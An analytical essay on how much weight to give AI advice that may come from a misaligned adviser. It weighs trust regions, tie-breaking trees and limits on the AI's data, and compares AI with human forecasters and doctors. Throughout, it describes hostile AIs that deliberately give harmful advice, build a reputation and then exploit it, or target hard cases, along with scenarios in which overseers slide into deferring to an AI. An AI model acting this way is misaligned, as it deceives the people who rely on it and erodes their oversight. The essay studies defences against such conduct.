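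Premise 1 is too favorable to honest people. A generation of economists who learned the same models may all underestimate the same danger, and averaging their forecasts will not reveal it. But the economists have no reason to hide the mistake, and others can look for it in their published work.

After a long run of good advice, a government might also check an AI's 10,000th recommendation less carefully than its first. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that severe failures may be too rare to correct this growing trust, so people may not notice that they trust the AI more than the evidence supports until a case with serious consequences. The paper presents a framework but no new measurements.

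### States and corporations are artificial agents too

The political scientist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people have lived for centuries with powerful artificial agents, namely states and corporations. These can do far more than any individual and can last indefinitely. In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), an interview with the journalist Helen Lewis, he traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an automaton. Hobbes expected this machine, which has no passions or beliefs, to make people safer and richer. Runciman thinks he was right, although states have also fought the worst wars in history and are capable of genocide. If nuclear war, climate change, engineered disease or killer robots destroy humanity, he expects it to be because people lost control of states and corporations.

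This reply somewhat weakens the argument about AI's aims, because human advisers can also have aims that conflict with the public's interests. A tobacco company that misled the public about smoking for decades was pursuing something other than public health. But the danger from such advisers does not make misaligned AI harmless, and a state that depended on a misaligned AI would face both dangers.

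The argument about variety still holds when AI is compared with states and corporations. There are many of both, and they compete, copy one another's successes and sometimes expose one another's failures. This would happen less in an AI monoculture.

The comparison supports the argument about human involvement, because states and corporations have so far depended on people who can hesitate or refuse. Runciman told Lewis that rival powers have a reason to remove those people. In a nuclear game of chicken, the side that leaves the button to a robot is more frightening, because the robot has no qualms. Kulveit and colleagues likewise fear that AI will follow institutions' existing bad incentives more effectively than people do.

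### Human advisers deceive too

Some of a government's human advisers lie, and spies and captured regulators have done great harm. The formula above also applies to them. Suppose that 2% of the people senior enough to advise on military networks secretly work for someone else and would give bad advice on that decision. Adding honest errors brings the human risk to about 3%, so the AI's *p* would have to exceed about 3% for the AI to be the more dangerous adviser. This is the most effective reply to the aim argument, because it turns a claim that AI is uniquely treacherous into a comparison of two probabilities, though both are hard to estimate.

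The reply that human advisers have similar faults is weaker against the other arguments. Human deceivers work for different people and may betray one another, whereas copies of one misaligned AI might pursue the same aim in every ministry that used them, so a lack of variety would make the problem of aims worse. The existence of dishonest human advisers also doesn't restore the restraint that disappears when an institution no longer needs honest ones. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, accept that people, who now produce and check knowledge, make mistakes. But they argue that AI could still increase the harm by making human review obsolete, manipulating individuals and speeding up innovation beyond society's ability to adapt.

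Economists have a general theory of untrustworthy helpers, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent, such as an employee, who has different interests and knows things the principal does not. The gain an agent can extract from this position is called an agency rent. The theory does not distinguish between human and artificial agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined several kinds of AI scheming under other names. Robin Hanson used the theory against the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that AI systems will seek influence until people "could not recover from a correlated automation failure" (quoted in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*). Hanson thinks anyone who believes AI agents are radically different from the agents economists have studied should have to show why.

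Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed this literature, consulted economists who work on contracts, and concluded that the findings do not transfer easily to AI. They found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. The great majority of models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, which rules out a catastrophic surprise. Small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its results.

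Agency rents also exclude much of what Christiano fears. If a worker spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, the employer's loss is not an agency rent. Similarly, AI systems might earn ordinary rents for years and then use the accumulated wealth and influence against people. Carlier and Davidson think new economic models could at least estimate how large the rents would be. Harder monitoring and more complex tasks would raise them, but competition might lower them, since copying an AI is much easier than training another human expert.

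Most of the theory also assumes that courts will enforce contracts. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong objects that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's reply works only if institutions can detect and punish powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson answer that people would quickly stop using AI systems they could not hold to an agreement. A reader of their post doubted that people would notice so quickly, which is reasonable if the first serious breach comes after years of good service.

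The economics therefore bears mainly on the aim argument, where it raises useful questions about incentives and monitoring but gives no reassuring answer. It does not address the variety argument, because an adviser kept honest by a contract can still give a thousand clients the same mistaken advice. It also does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about what rulers will do with agents that obey them perfectly. Carlier and Davidson suggest that the history of kings and national leaders killed by their own guards may be a closer parallel to many AI risks than the usual models of employers and workers.

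## The view that the risk depends on how much weight the advice gets

One hospital might let an AI decide which patients get a scan, while another might let the same AI influence only cases where a doctor was already undecided. If the AI turned out to be hostile or broken, it would do far more damage at the first hospital. On this view, whether AI advice adds a risk or replaces one depends on how far people let the advice move their decisions and on whom they would otherwise have asked.

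People already delegate in this limited way. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a client who would rather not pay a financial adviser's fees but hires the adviser anyway, because the better investments are worth more than the fees. Herrmann and colleagues prove that letting an AI make every possible decision is rational only if a user who learned what the AI believed and wanted would agree with its choices, which is a very strict condition. Letting it make one kind of decision can be rational despite much larger disagreements.

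For example, suppose an AI always gives a 60% chance of rain before a wet day and a 40% chance before a dry one. It is badly underconfident, but a user who could only guess would never do worse by letting it accept or refuse bets on rain for her. Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable AI may get its user into situations she would never have faced alone, such as high-stakes automated negotiations, and that she should take those situations into account too. Their proofs assume perfectly consistent decision-makers, which neither people nor current AI systems are, so they offer the results as a benchmark.

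### The trust region

The economists Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, calculate how much weight to give an adviser who may be hostile. A decision-maker has some information of her own, and the adviser knows something else that matters. With a known probability α, the adviser is aligned and truthfully reports what it believes. Otherwise it may report anything. The decision-maker judges each way of using the advice by the average payoff it guarantees:

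*guarantee = α × (payoff with a truthful adviser) + (1 − α) × (payoff with the most harmful adviser possible)*

Dworczak and Smolin plan for the worst case because the user cannot rule out any particular output from a misaligned AI. They do not predict that such an AI will try to do as much harm as it can.

They prove that the best policy always amounts to choosing a trust region, a set of reports that the decision-maker takes at face value. She treats any report outside the region as if it lay on its edge. When a question has two possible answers, the region is a range of probabilities around what she believed beforehand. A wider region helps her if the adviser is truthful and hurts her if it is hostile. She leaves the most extreme reports out of the region because a truthful adviser would rarely send them, while a hostile one would send them often if she took them at face value.

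Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to order more tests for a patient who has an even chance of being sick. The example assumes that needless tests and missed illnesses are equally bad, and that the doctor and the AI have separate evidence. If α is 75%, the trust region runs from 36% to 64%, so when the AI reports a 99% chance of illness, the doctor should treat that as 64%. If her own evidence puts the chance at 30%, the combined estimate is 43%, and she orders no tests. If her evidence puts it at 40%, the combined estimate is 54%, and she orders them. Taking the AI's report at face value would have raised her estimate to 98% in the first case.

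So the AI can change the doctor's decision when she is unsure, but not when she is fairly confident. The region widens as trust grows, to between 24% and 76% when α is 90%, and to between 8% and 92% when α is 99%. If missing an illness is worse than ordering needless tests, the region moves upward, and she gives more weight to alarming reports and less to reassuring ones. Dworczak and Smolin point out that hospitals already mostly use imaging AI in a similar way, either as a second reader or to decide which scans a doctor should see first.

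Such a rule also helps people who have no time to check advice. The benefits officer with 120 recommendations a day could let an AI settle ordinary awards and have the software send any proposal to cut off a family's whole income to a colleague with time to examine it. Dworczak and Smolin recommend writing such rules in advance instead of judging case by case how much to trust the system. They are "cautiously optimistic" about AI in high-stakes decisions, provided a human keeps the final say.

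But the doctor could give the AI partial weight only because she also had evidence of her own. Many people who depend on advice have no such evidence and must answer yes or no. For them, the best policy is almost always to follow the adviser every time or to ignore it every time.

### How little trust can be enough

Dworczak and Smolin also ask how large α must be for the advice to be worth having at all. If every change in the decision-maker's beliefs would help her choose better, an α above one half is always enough. A hostile adviser can make the advice worthless only by cancelling out the truthful reports with false ones. Because it knows no more than a truthful adviser would, it can cancel them completely only if it is at least as likely as the truthful adviser to be the one reporting.

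With two possible states of the world, such as sick and healthy, the threshold for α also cannot be lower than one half. Suppose the AI knows which patients are sick and gives the opposite verdict when it is hostile. If α is exactly one half, sick and healthy patients are equally likely to get the verdict "sick", so the doctor learns nothing. If α is lower, the hostile AI can get the same result by sometimes telling the truth.

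When there are more possibilities, the necessary α can fall as low as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of possibilities. Suppose there are *N* possible diagnoses and the AI knows the right one. Its reports are worthless only if the chance of it naming each diagnosis is the same whatever the truth is. A truthful AI names the right diagnosis, so each diagnosis has at least an α chance of being named when it is correct. For the reports to be worthless, each would need at least that chance when it is wrong too. The *N* probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so a hostile AI cannot make the reports worthless once α exceeds 1/*N*.

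Suppose a fever has four equally likely causes and the AI is only 30% likely to be truthful. A doctor who follows its advice will choose the right treatment at least 30% of the time, compared with 25% if she guesses. The AI is worth following even though it is probably hostile, because the worst it can do is name a wrong cause, and she would probably have guessed wrong anyway. It is no longer worth following if one of the wrong treatments would kill the patient, because a hostile AI would recommend that one.

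### Replacing a human adviser

The doctor with the fever patient had nobody else to ask. Someone who gives up a competent human adviser needs to trust the AI more than she did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decision has a payoff of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The AI is right 90% of the time if it is aligned and 10% of the time if it is hostile, because a hostile AI recommends the opposite of what it believes. Following it guarantees an average payoff of

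*0.9α + 0.1(1 − α) = 0.1 + 0.8α*

The AI beats a coin flip if α is above 0.5. To beat a human adviser who is right 70% of the time, it needs an α above 0.75. The requirement rises quickly as the human adviser gets better:

| How often the human adviser is right | α needed before the AI is the safer choice |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin flip) | above 0.5 |
| 60% | above 0.625 |
| 70% | above 0.75 |
| 80% | above 0.875 |
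| 90% | no α is high enough |

If α is 0.8, following the AI guarantees an accuracy of 74%. The AI would then reduce the risk in a clinic whose doctors are right 70% of the time and increase it in one whose doctors are right 80% of the time.

As in the earlier example about military networks, making the AI more accurate helps little. If it were right 99% of the time when aligned and wrong 99% of the time when hostile, the α needed to justify replacing the adviser who is right 70% of the time would fall only from 0.75 to about 0.70.

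The human adviser may also be dishonest. Let β be the probability that the human is honest, and suppose a dishonest one also recommends the opposite of what they believe, and so is right only 30% of the time. Following the human then guarantees 0.3 + 0.4β, and the AI is the safer choice if

*α > 0.25 + 0.5β*

If the human is certainly honest, this gives 0.75 again. A 10% chance that the human is dishonest lowers it to 0.7, and a 20% chance lowers it to 0.65. It never falls below 0.5, because at that point the user should ignore both advisers and flip a coin. But if the 70% comes from a record that already includes dishonest advice, lowering it again would count the dishonesty twice. The adjustment makes sense only for dishonesty that the record does not show, such as when an official has been waiting for one important decision to give dishonest advice.

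Adding the AI while keeping the human adviser does not by itself lower the requirement. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, the user has to side with one of them, and always siding with the AI is the same as never consulting the human. Dworczak and Smolin's formula for yes-or-no decisions, applied to someone who has already heard the 70% adviser, again gives 0.75. The user needs a third opinion to give the AI some of the weight but not all of it.

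### A second person to break ties

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a method they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They calculated how the tree would have performed by pairing up people who had judged the same cases without AI, but did not test it live.

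The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The weakest third of participants gained the most, about 8 points compared with 2 for the strongest third. When the AI was right and people had first given a different answer, those who saw its advice switched only 34% of the time, while the tree's tie-breaker chose the right answer 71% of the time.

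However, the tree did worse when the AI was wrong. People rejected wrong advice that contradicted them 80% of the time, but the tie-breaker rejected it only 47% of the time. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people without AI. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. That is a good reason to use the tree with an AI that makes honest errors, but average accuracy is little guide to how the tree would perform with an AI that might be hostile.

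Berger and colleagues' formula for the tree's accuracy can be used to estimate the effect of a hostile AI. Suppose both people are right 70% of the time, the AI is the one from the invented example, and everyone's errors are independent. The tree is then right 86.8% of the time if the AI is aligned and 53.2% if it is hostile. That is about 3 points less accurate than following the AI directly if the AI is aligned, and 43 points more accurate if it is hostile. The tree beats a single human adviser when α is above 0.5, compared with 0.75 for following the AI directly.

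Part of that improvement comes from the extra person. A majority vote among three people who are each right 70% of the time is right 78.4% of the time, and the tree beats that only if α is above 0.75. So an organisation that could get three human opinions has to trust the AI as much as before, though the tree would save it some work. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier study of six datasets, found that the method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a human majority vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

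Real errors are also correlated. People and AI tended to fail on the same cases, so the tie-breakers did badly when the AI was wrong. A hostile AI able to identify the cases people find hard could give bad advice only on those.

### Relying on AI where the decision is close

Even with a tree, a person has to judge every case. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) look for limits that work without anyone checking individual cases. They also drop the assumption that the user knows α. An organisation works out a best case, in which the AI is aligned and its data are useful, and a worst case, in which the AI is hostile and uses the data to pick victims. It then weighs the two according to how cautious it is.

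In Fudenberg and Liang's main example, scaled up to 900 patients, a treatment would help 400 people and harm 500. Each person helped counts as +1 and each person harmed as −1. An organisation that cannot tell the patients apart should treat nobody, which scores 0 whether or not the AI is hostile. They call this the distrust point. At the reliance point, the organisation lets the AI choose whom to treat but fixes the number at 400. An aligned AI could choose the 400 who would benefit and score +400, while a hostile one could choose 400 who would be harmed and score −400. If the organisation gives five-eighths of the weight to the worst case, the weighted average is −100, so it should treat nobody.

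The organisation can do better by limiting the AI's data. Suppose it provides only data that never identify a patient as having less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and lets the AI treat 150 people. In the best case all 150 benefit. In the worst case 50 benefit and 100 are harmed, for a score of −50. Weighted as before, the two cases come to +25. For a treatment that usually fails, a cautious organisation should therefore give the AI data that could show who would clearly benefit and withhold data that could show who would clearly be harmed. Limiting only the number of patients is not enough, because each point gained in the best case then means a point lost in the worst case.

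The organisation also has to decide which groups of patients to use the AI for. Fudenberg and Liang imagine a treatment that works for 4 in 9 people aged 18 to 39, 7 in 10 of those aged 40 to 75, and 1 in 10 of those over 75. As the organisation becomes more cautious, it should stop relying on the AI for the oldest group first, then the middle group, then the youngest. It should keep the AI longest where the success rate is closest to one half, because that is where the decision to treat is least clear without the AI.

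This is because restricting the data cannot guarantee the treated patients a success rate above the average for their group. In the youngest group, the guaranteed rate can come close to 44%, so a hostile AI could do only slightly more harm than good. Among the over-75s, it cannot exceed 10%, so a hostile AI could harm nine out of ten people it chose to treat. In the middle group, where the organisation would otherwise treat everyone, the same reasoning applies to the patients the AI leaves untreated.

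Dworczak and Smolin's doctor and Fudenberg and Liang's organisation both let AI settle close decisions but stop it from overturning clear ones. This is reasonable protection against a hostile adviser, but it gives up some of the value of a good one. If an aligned AI could find the one patient in ten over 75 who would benefit, it might do more for that group than any doctor, but a cautious organisation would never let it try. The organisation must also know how much its data reveal, which is difficult if the AI can see patterns in a medical image that no doctor can.

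### Reputation and an unknown α

These models describe a single decision, but a real adviser makes many recommendations, and its users revise their trust as they go. In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Sobel (1985) modelled someone who must repeatedly decide whether to trust an adviser with uncertain motives. The adviser becomes credible by being accurate and useful for a long time, and in some situations it then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

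This makes it risky to raise α after every good answer. A misaligned adviser can have the same record on minor questions as an honest one, so a user who began with an α of 0.75 should still be at 0.75 after a thousand good answers to such questions. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that an organisation could delegate early to learn whether an AI is aligned, at the risk of some early harm, but it would learn something only if a misaligned AI misbehaved early.

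Dworczak and Smolin also assume that the user knows α. If she knows only that it lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, she cannot tell whether the AI is safer than the 70% adviser, because the threshold of 0.75 falls inside that range. She can narrow the range only if someone can detect hidden aims. An α of 0.75 means a one-in-four chance that the adviser is hostile, perhaps in every office that uses it, so it does not guarantee that three-quarters of the advice will be honest. The thresholds also apply only if losses have a limit, since with unlimited losses any chance of hostility could make the advice too risky.

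### Whether people can afford to limit AI

The most serious objection to this view is that people may not be free to decide how much weight AI advice gets. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicts that refusing to defer may become uncompetitive. He expects people to defer on some tasks at first while keeping control of others. Later, human work could become too slow to be worth including. He thinks systems about as capable as the best human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. At that speed, an AI could do a month of human work in the day it spends waiting for a person to approve its last step.

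The caution built into the hybrid confirmation tree sacrifices more accuracy as the AI improves. In the invented example, when an aligned AI is right 90% of the time, the tree is about 3 points less accurate than the AI alone. If the AI were perfect, the tree would still be wrong in 9% of cases, because two mistaken people would outvote it. Berger and colleagues found something similar when people had to spot fake hotel reviews, a task in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. When the AI also showed people its reasons, the tree did worse than ordinary advice in three of the seven versions of that task. Many of the systems in their datasets were weak by current standards. ChatGPT 3.5, which judged news headlines, was right only 52% of the time. With today's models, the human tie-breaker would more often be a weaker judge than the AI.

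Greenblatt writes that deferring to AI in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be much better. If people must defer, he wants them to use AI only slightly more capable than the job requires, because he expects less capable systems to be less likely to scheme. He gives well-prepared AIs more than a 90% chance of managing the remaining risks, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. But that estimate assumes the AIs aren't scheming to begin with, and he thinks developers will probably be unsure about that.

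His argument is strongest where rivals can punish delay, as in an arms race or a contest between AI companies. A hospital that sends doubtful scans to a second doctor loses some money and time, but a competitor is unlikely to destroy it for that. Regulators could also require every hospital to do the same, so that none would fall behind the others. Limited reliance may therefore last for a long time in medicine after it has become too much of a disadvantage in cyber defence.

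People can also give up their influence without meaning to. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes handing over trust, when an AI could seriously harm people if it chose to, from handing over decisions, when the AI in practice makes the choices, even if a human formally approves them. In one of the group's scenarios, a committee oversees a superintelligent AI that negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The committee can object, but each time it has, the AI has patiently explained why it was wrong and the members have come to agree. They now approve whatever the AI proposes, though they never decided to give its advice unlimited weight and had what looked like a good reason each time they gave way.

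The AI Futures Project expects people in charge of AI programmes to hand over trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and to hand over decisions too late, after human involvement has begun to do more harm than good. Commenters on the draft disputed parts of this. One pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all chose to, yet nobody says its shareholders have handed over trust. The commenter suggested asking instead how much oversight there is and how many separate AIs share the power. Another asked about a president who makes every decision personally but bases them all on an AI's briefings, which the commenter called "decision handoff in disguise". A trust region would help that president only if some of the information came from a source other than the AI.

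Greenblatt replied that giving up control may be right even when there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. The threshold calculation gives the same result for anyone whose other choices are bad enough. For example, a government that expected to lose a war without AI advice could rationally follow an adviser it would never trust in peacetime.

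## How often human experts are wrong, and how AI does on the same tasks

The added risk of AI advice depends on how often the human advisers it replaces are wrong. The examples so far have used invented figures for this error rate, but researchers have measured it for tasks where the truth comes out fairly soon, such as predicting elections, diagnosing disease and tracking hurricanes. Human experts do barely better than chance on some of these tasks, while on others only the best AI systems match them.

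### Forecasting world events

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened:

*Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a ceasefire an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they believe.

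The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing how well political and economic experts predict events, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He and the journalist Dan Gardner summarised them in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political judgment*, explains that each participant divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. On average, the experts were slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were more accurate than all of them.

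Qualifications and access to classified information made little difference. Gardner and Tetlock write that people with doctorates and professorships predict politics and economics almost no better than an attentive reader of a good news magazine. How the experts thought mattered more. Those who applied one big idea everywhere, and often called outcomes certain or impossible, did worse than random guessing, while those who drew on many sources and readily said "maybe" did better than guessing and sometimes better than the simple rule.

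In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins partly defends the experts. They were filling in a survey with nothing at stake, and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. The questions also offered only plausible outcomes, so experts got no credit for ruling out absurd ones, such as the economy growing by a million per cent. But Collins finds it harder to excuse how badly they did in their own fields.

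Some people forecast much better than the experts in Tetlock's first study. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency serving US intelligence ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Tetlock's team won, and its best members became known as superforecasters. Researchers have since mostly compared AI with superforecasters, which is a demanding standard because most governments take advice from people more like the experts in the first study.

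### AI against superforecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. It asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so no AI can have read the answers. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already given odds. "Dataset" questions come from public statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by a tenth. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) put 200 questions to superforecasters, members of the public and language models. The superforecasters clearly beat the best model. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives their Brier score as 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best model, which had seen a human crowd's forecasts.

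Two years later the gap had almost closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The leading system, built by Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning.

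*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that by October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on ForecastBench's index and the best specialised AI scored 68.8. The index gives 50 to someone who always answers 50% and 100 to someone who is always certain and always right, so both scores are closer to guessing than to perfection. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, which a forecaster would get by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened.

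Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. So the AI that matches superforecasters is a specially tuned model, not the chatbot most people consult. The difference may not last, since *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts ordinary models only about six months behind the specialised ones.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last surveyed superforecasters in 2024 and still compares newer AI systems with that result. The superforecasters also worked largely alone in 2024, with little chance to update their forecasts, although earlier experiments had found that teams outperform individuals. The institute adjusts statistically for how hard different sets of questions are, and concedes that this method becomes less reliable with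 time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) avoided the adjustment by testing an AI system on questions from the 2024 study, and found it indistinguishable from superforecasters. But many of the answers were public by then, so the result is valid only if the AI had no access to them.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI forecasters copy people. When GPT-4.5 had access to prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest rates, an AI system did as well as the market, but according to its own explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. An AI that gets its accuracy from human traders would be a poor replacement for them.

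However, copying cannot explain everything. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions. The models could research the questions using only material published before July 1, 2026, and could not access known prediction-market sites. On the 54 questions that were also on Polymarket, a prediction market, the leading models matched the market's accuracy, and the best three scored slightly above it. The models may still have seen the odds in news articles, and 54 questions is a small sample.

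In the same test, even the best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that from always answering 50%. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than that constant answer. They sometimes relied on unofficial reports instead of newer official statements, followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, or applied sound evidence to the wrong case. How much a model read mattered more than how well it forecast without research. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained less from research than models that read more.

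The forecasting site Metaculus tests AI against current human forecasts, which answers part of Good Judgment's complaint. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that is like the professionals giving the true outcome a 50.1% chance and the AI team giving it 50%. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, which is like giving the true outcome a 61% chance instead of 50%.

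Four of the ten professionals beat every AI system. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team made up of all 274 AI entrants trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a government that picked its AI advisers without testing them could do much worse than one that tested them first.

People did worse in another Metaculus competition, the summer Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, on August 20. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

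Superforecasters can still do better than a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives them a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 US Senate races, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket. The scores are based on the Democrat winning Alaska, where the race was still undecided, but superforecasters would also lead if she lost. About two-fifths of the gap came from Iowa, where they gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%, so a different result in one race could have changed the gap considerably. The comparison did not include an AI forecaster.

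On questions like these, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, and probably much better than the experts in Tetlock's first study. They are also far easier to consult. Alexander writes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. But Harford thinks a government would lose something by asking a machine instead, because officials and experts who forecast together have to think the problem through. He cites research by Tetlock and others which found that forecasting tournaments tend to reduce participants' political polarisation.

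### Judgment against simple formulas

Long before language models existed, psychologists found that simple formulas could predict some outcomes better than experts. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether students would succeed or released prisoners would reoffend. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

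*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared experts' predictions with those of formulas in 136 studies from medicine, psychology and related fields. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Experience did not improve the experts' results relative to the formulas. The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, perhaps because the conversation distracted them from duller but more reliable facts.

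Formulas can't account for factors their designers left out. In Meehl's example, a formula might give a 90% chance that a man who goes to the cinema every week will go tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Experts are right to overrule a formula in such cases, but they can also see exceptions where there are none. The results of Grove and colleagues suggest that the exceptions experts make don't compensate for their inconsistency.

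These studies strongly support using a tested formula for routine predictions, but they provide less evidence about language models. Part of a formula's advantage over people is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a language model can give a different answer each time.

### A task on which AI was worse and less consistent

That inconsistency hurt performance in a test that Perrett, Elliott and colleagues report in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026). The test used a 2016 competition in which each team of statisticians wrote one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets, without seeing the data. The organisers had generated the outcomes artificially, so they knew the true effects and could measure how far off each estimate was.

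Perrett and colleagues gave the competition's instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and collected 20 separate programs. Three did not run, and five gave absurd results. Two of those five had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where an effect of 0.8 counts as large. Eight programs did about as well as mid-ranked human entries. None matched the best human entries, which used methods that were already ten years old.

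Average error varied little between the human teams, with a standard deviation of 0.029, while the standard deviation for the AI programs was in the billions. That variation matters because someone who asks an AI for advice usually asks once. On this task, a single request had a 40% chance of producing a program that crashed or gave absurd results, and a 40% chance of producing a respectable one.

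The eight respectable programs may have been more misleading than an error of 100 billion standard deviations, which is easy to notice. Their estimates looked plausible, and each came with a range that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time. But the programs' ranges missed the true effect more often than those of most human experts, even though the programs' ranges were wider, so they would have given a reader too much confidence in the estimates.

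It is fair to object that a skilled user could have got much more out of the model. Most of the worst programs tried to build a complicated method from scratch, while the eight respectable ones used an existing software package. Running all 20 programs and taking the median estimate would also have avoided the absurd results. Perrett and colleagues reply that better instructions would have reflected the expertise of the person writing them. That is right for users who depend on the advice, since they could not have written those instructions. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the failure rates are out of date.

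### Diagnosis and treatment

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of Serious Harms from Diagnostic Error in the USA*, estimated that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year, with a plausible range from 598,000 to just over a million. They reached this figure by multiplying the number of new cases of dangerous diseases by rates of misdiagnosis and serious harm from earlier studies, then scaling the result up to cover all diseases.

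On average, doctors missed or delayed the diagnosis in about 11% of cases of the diseases studied. The rate ranged from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62% for spinal abscesses, with strokes at 17.5%. The low rate for heart attacks suggests that human institutions can become very good at a task they concentrate on.

An AI can diagnose well on its own and still do little to improve the diagnoses of doctors who use it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access could have scored much higher by following its advice.

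In a later trial, doctors made better use of the same model. Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how they would manage five cases based on real patient records. Those who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who did not, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their scores were about the same as those of GPT-4 alone. Managing a patient involves weighing several acceptable options, which may be easier to discuss with an AI than a diagnosis the doctor has already settled on.

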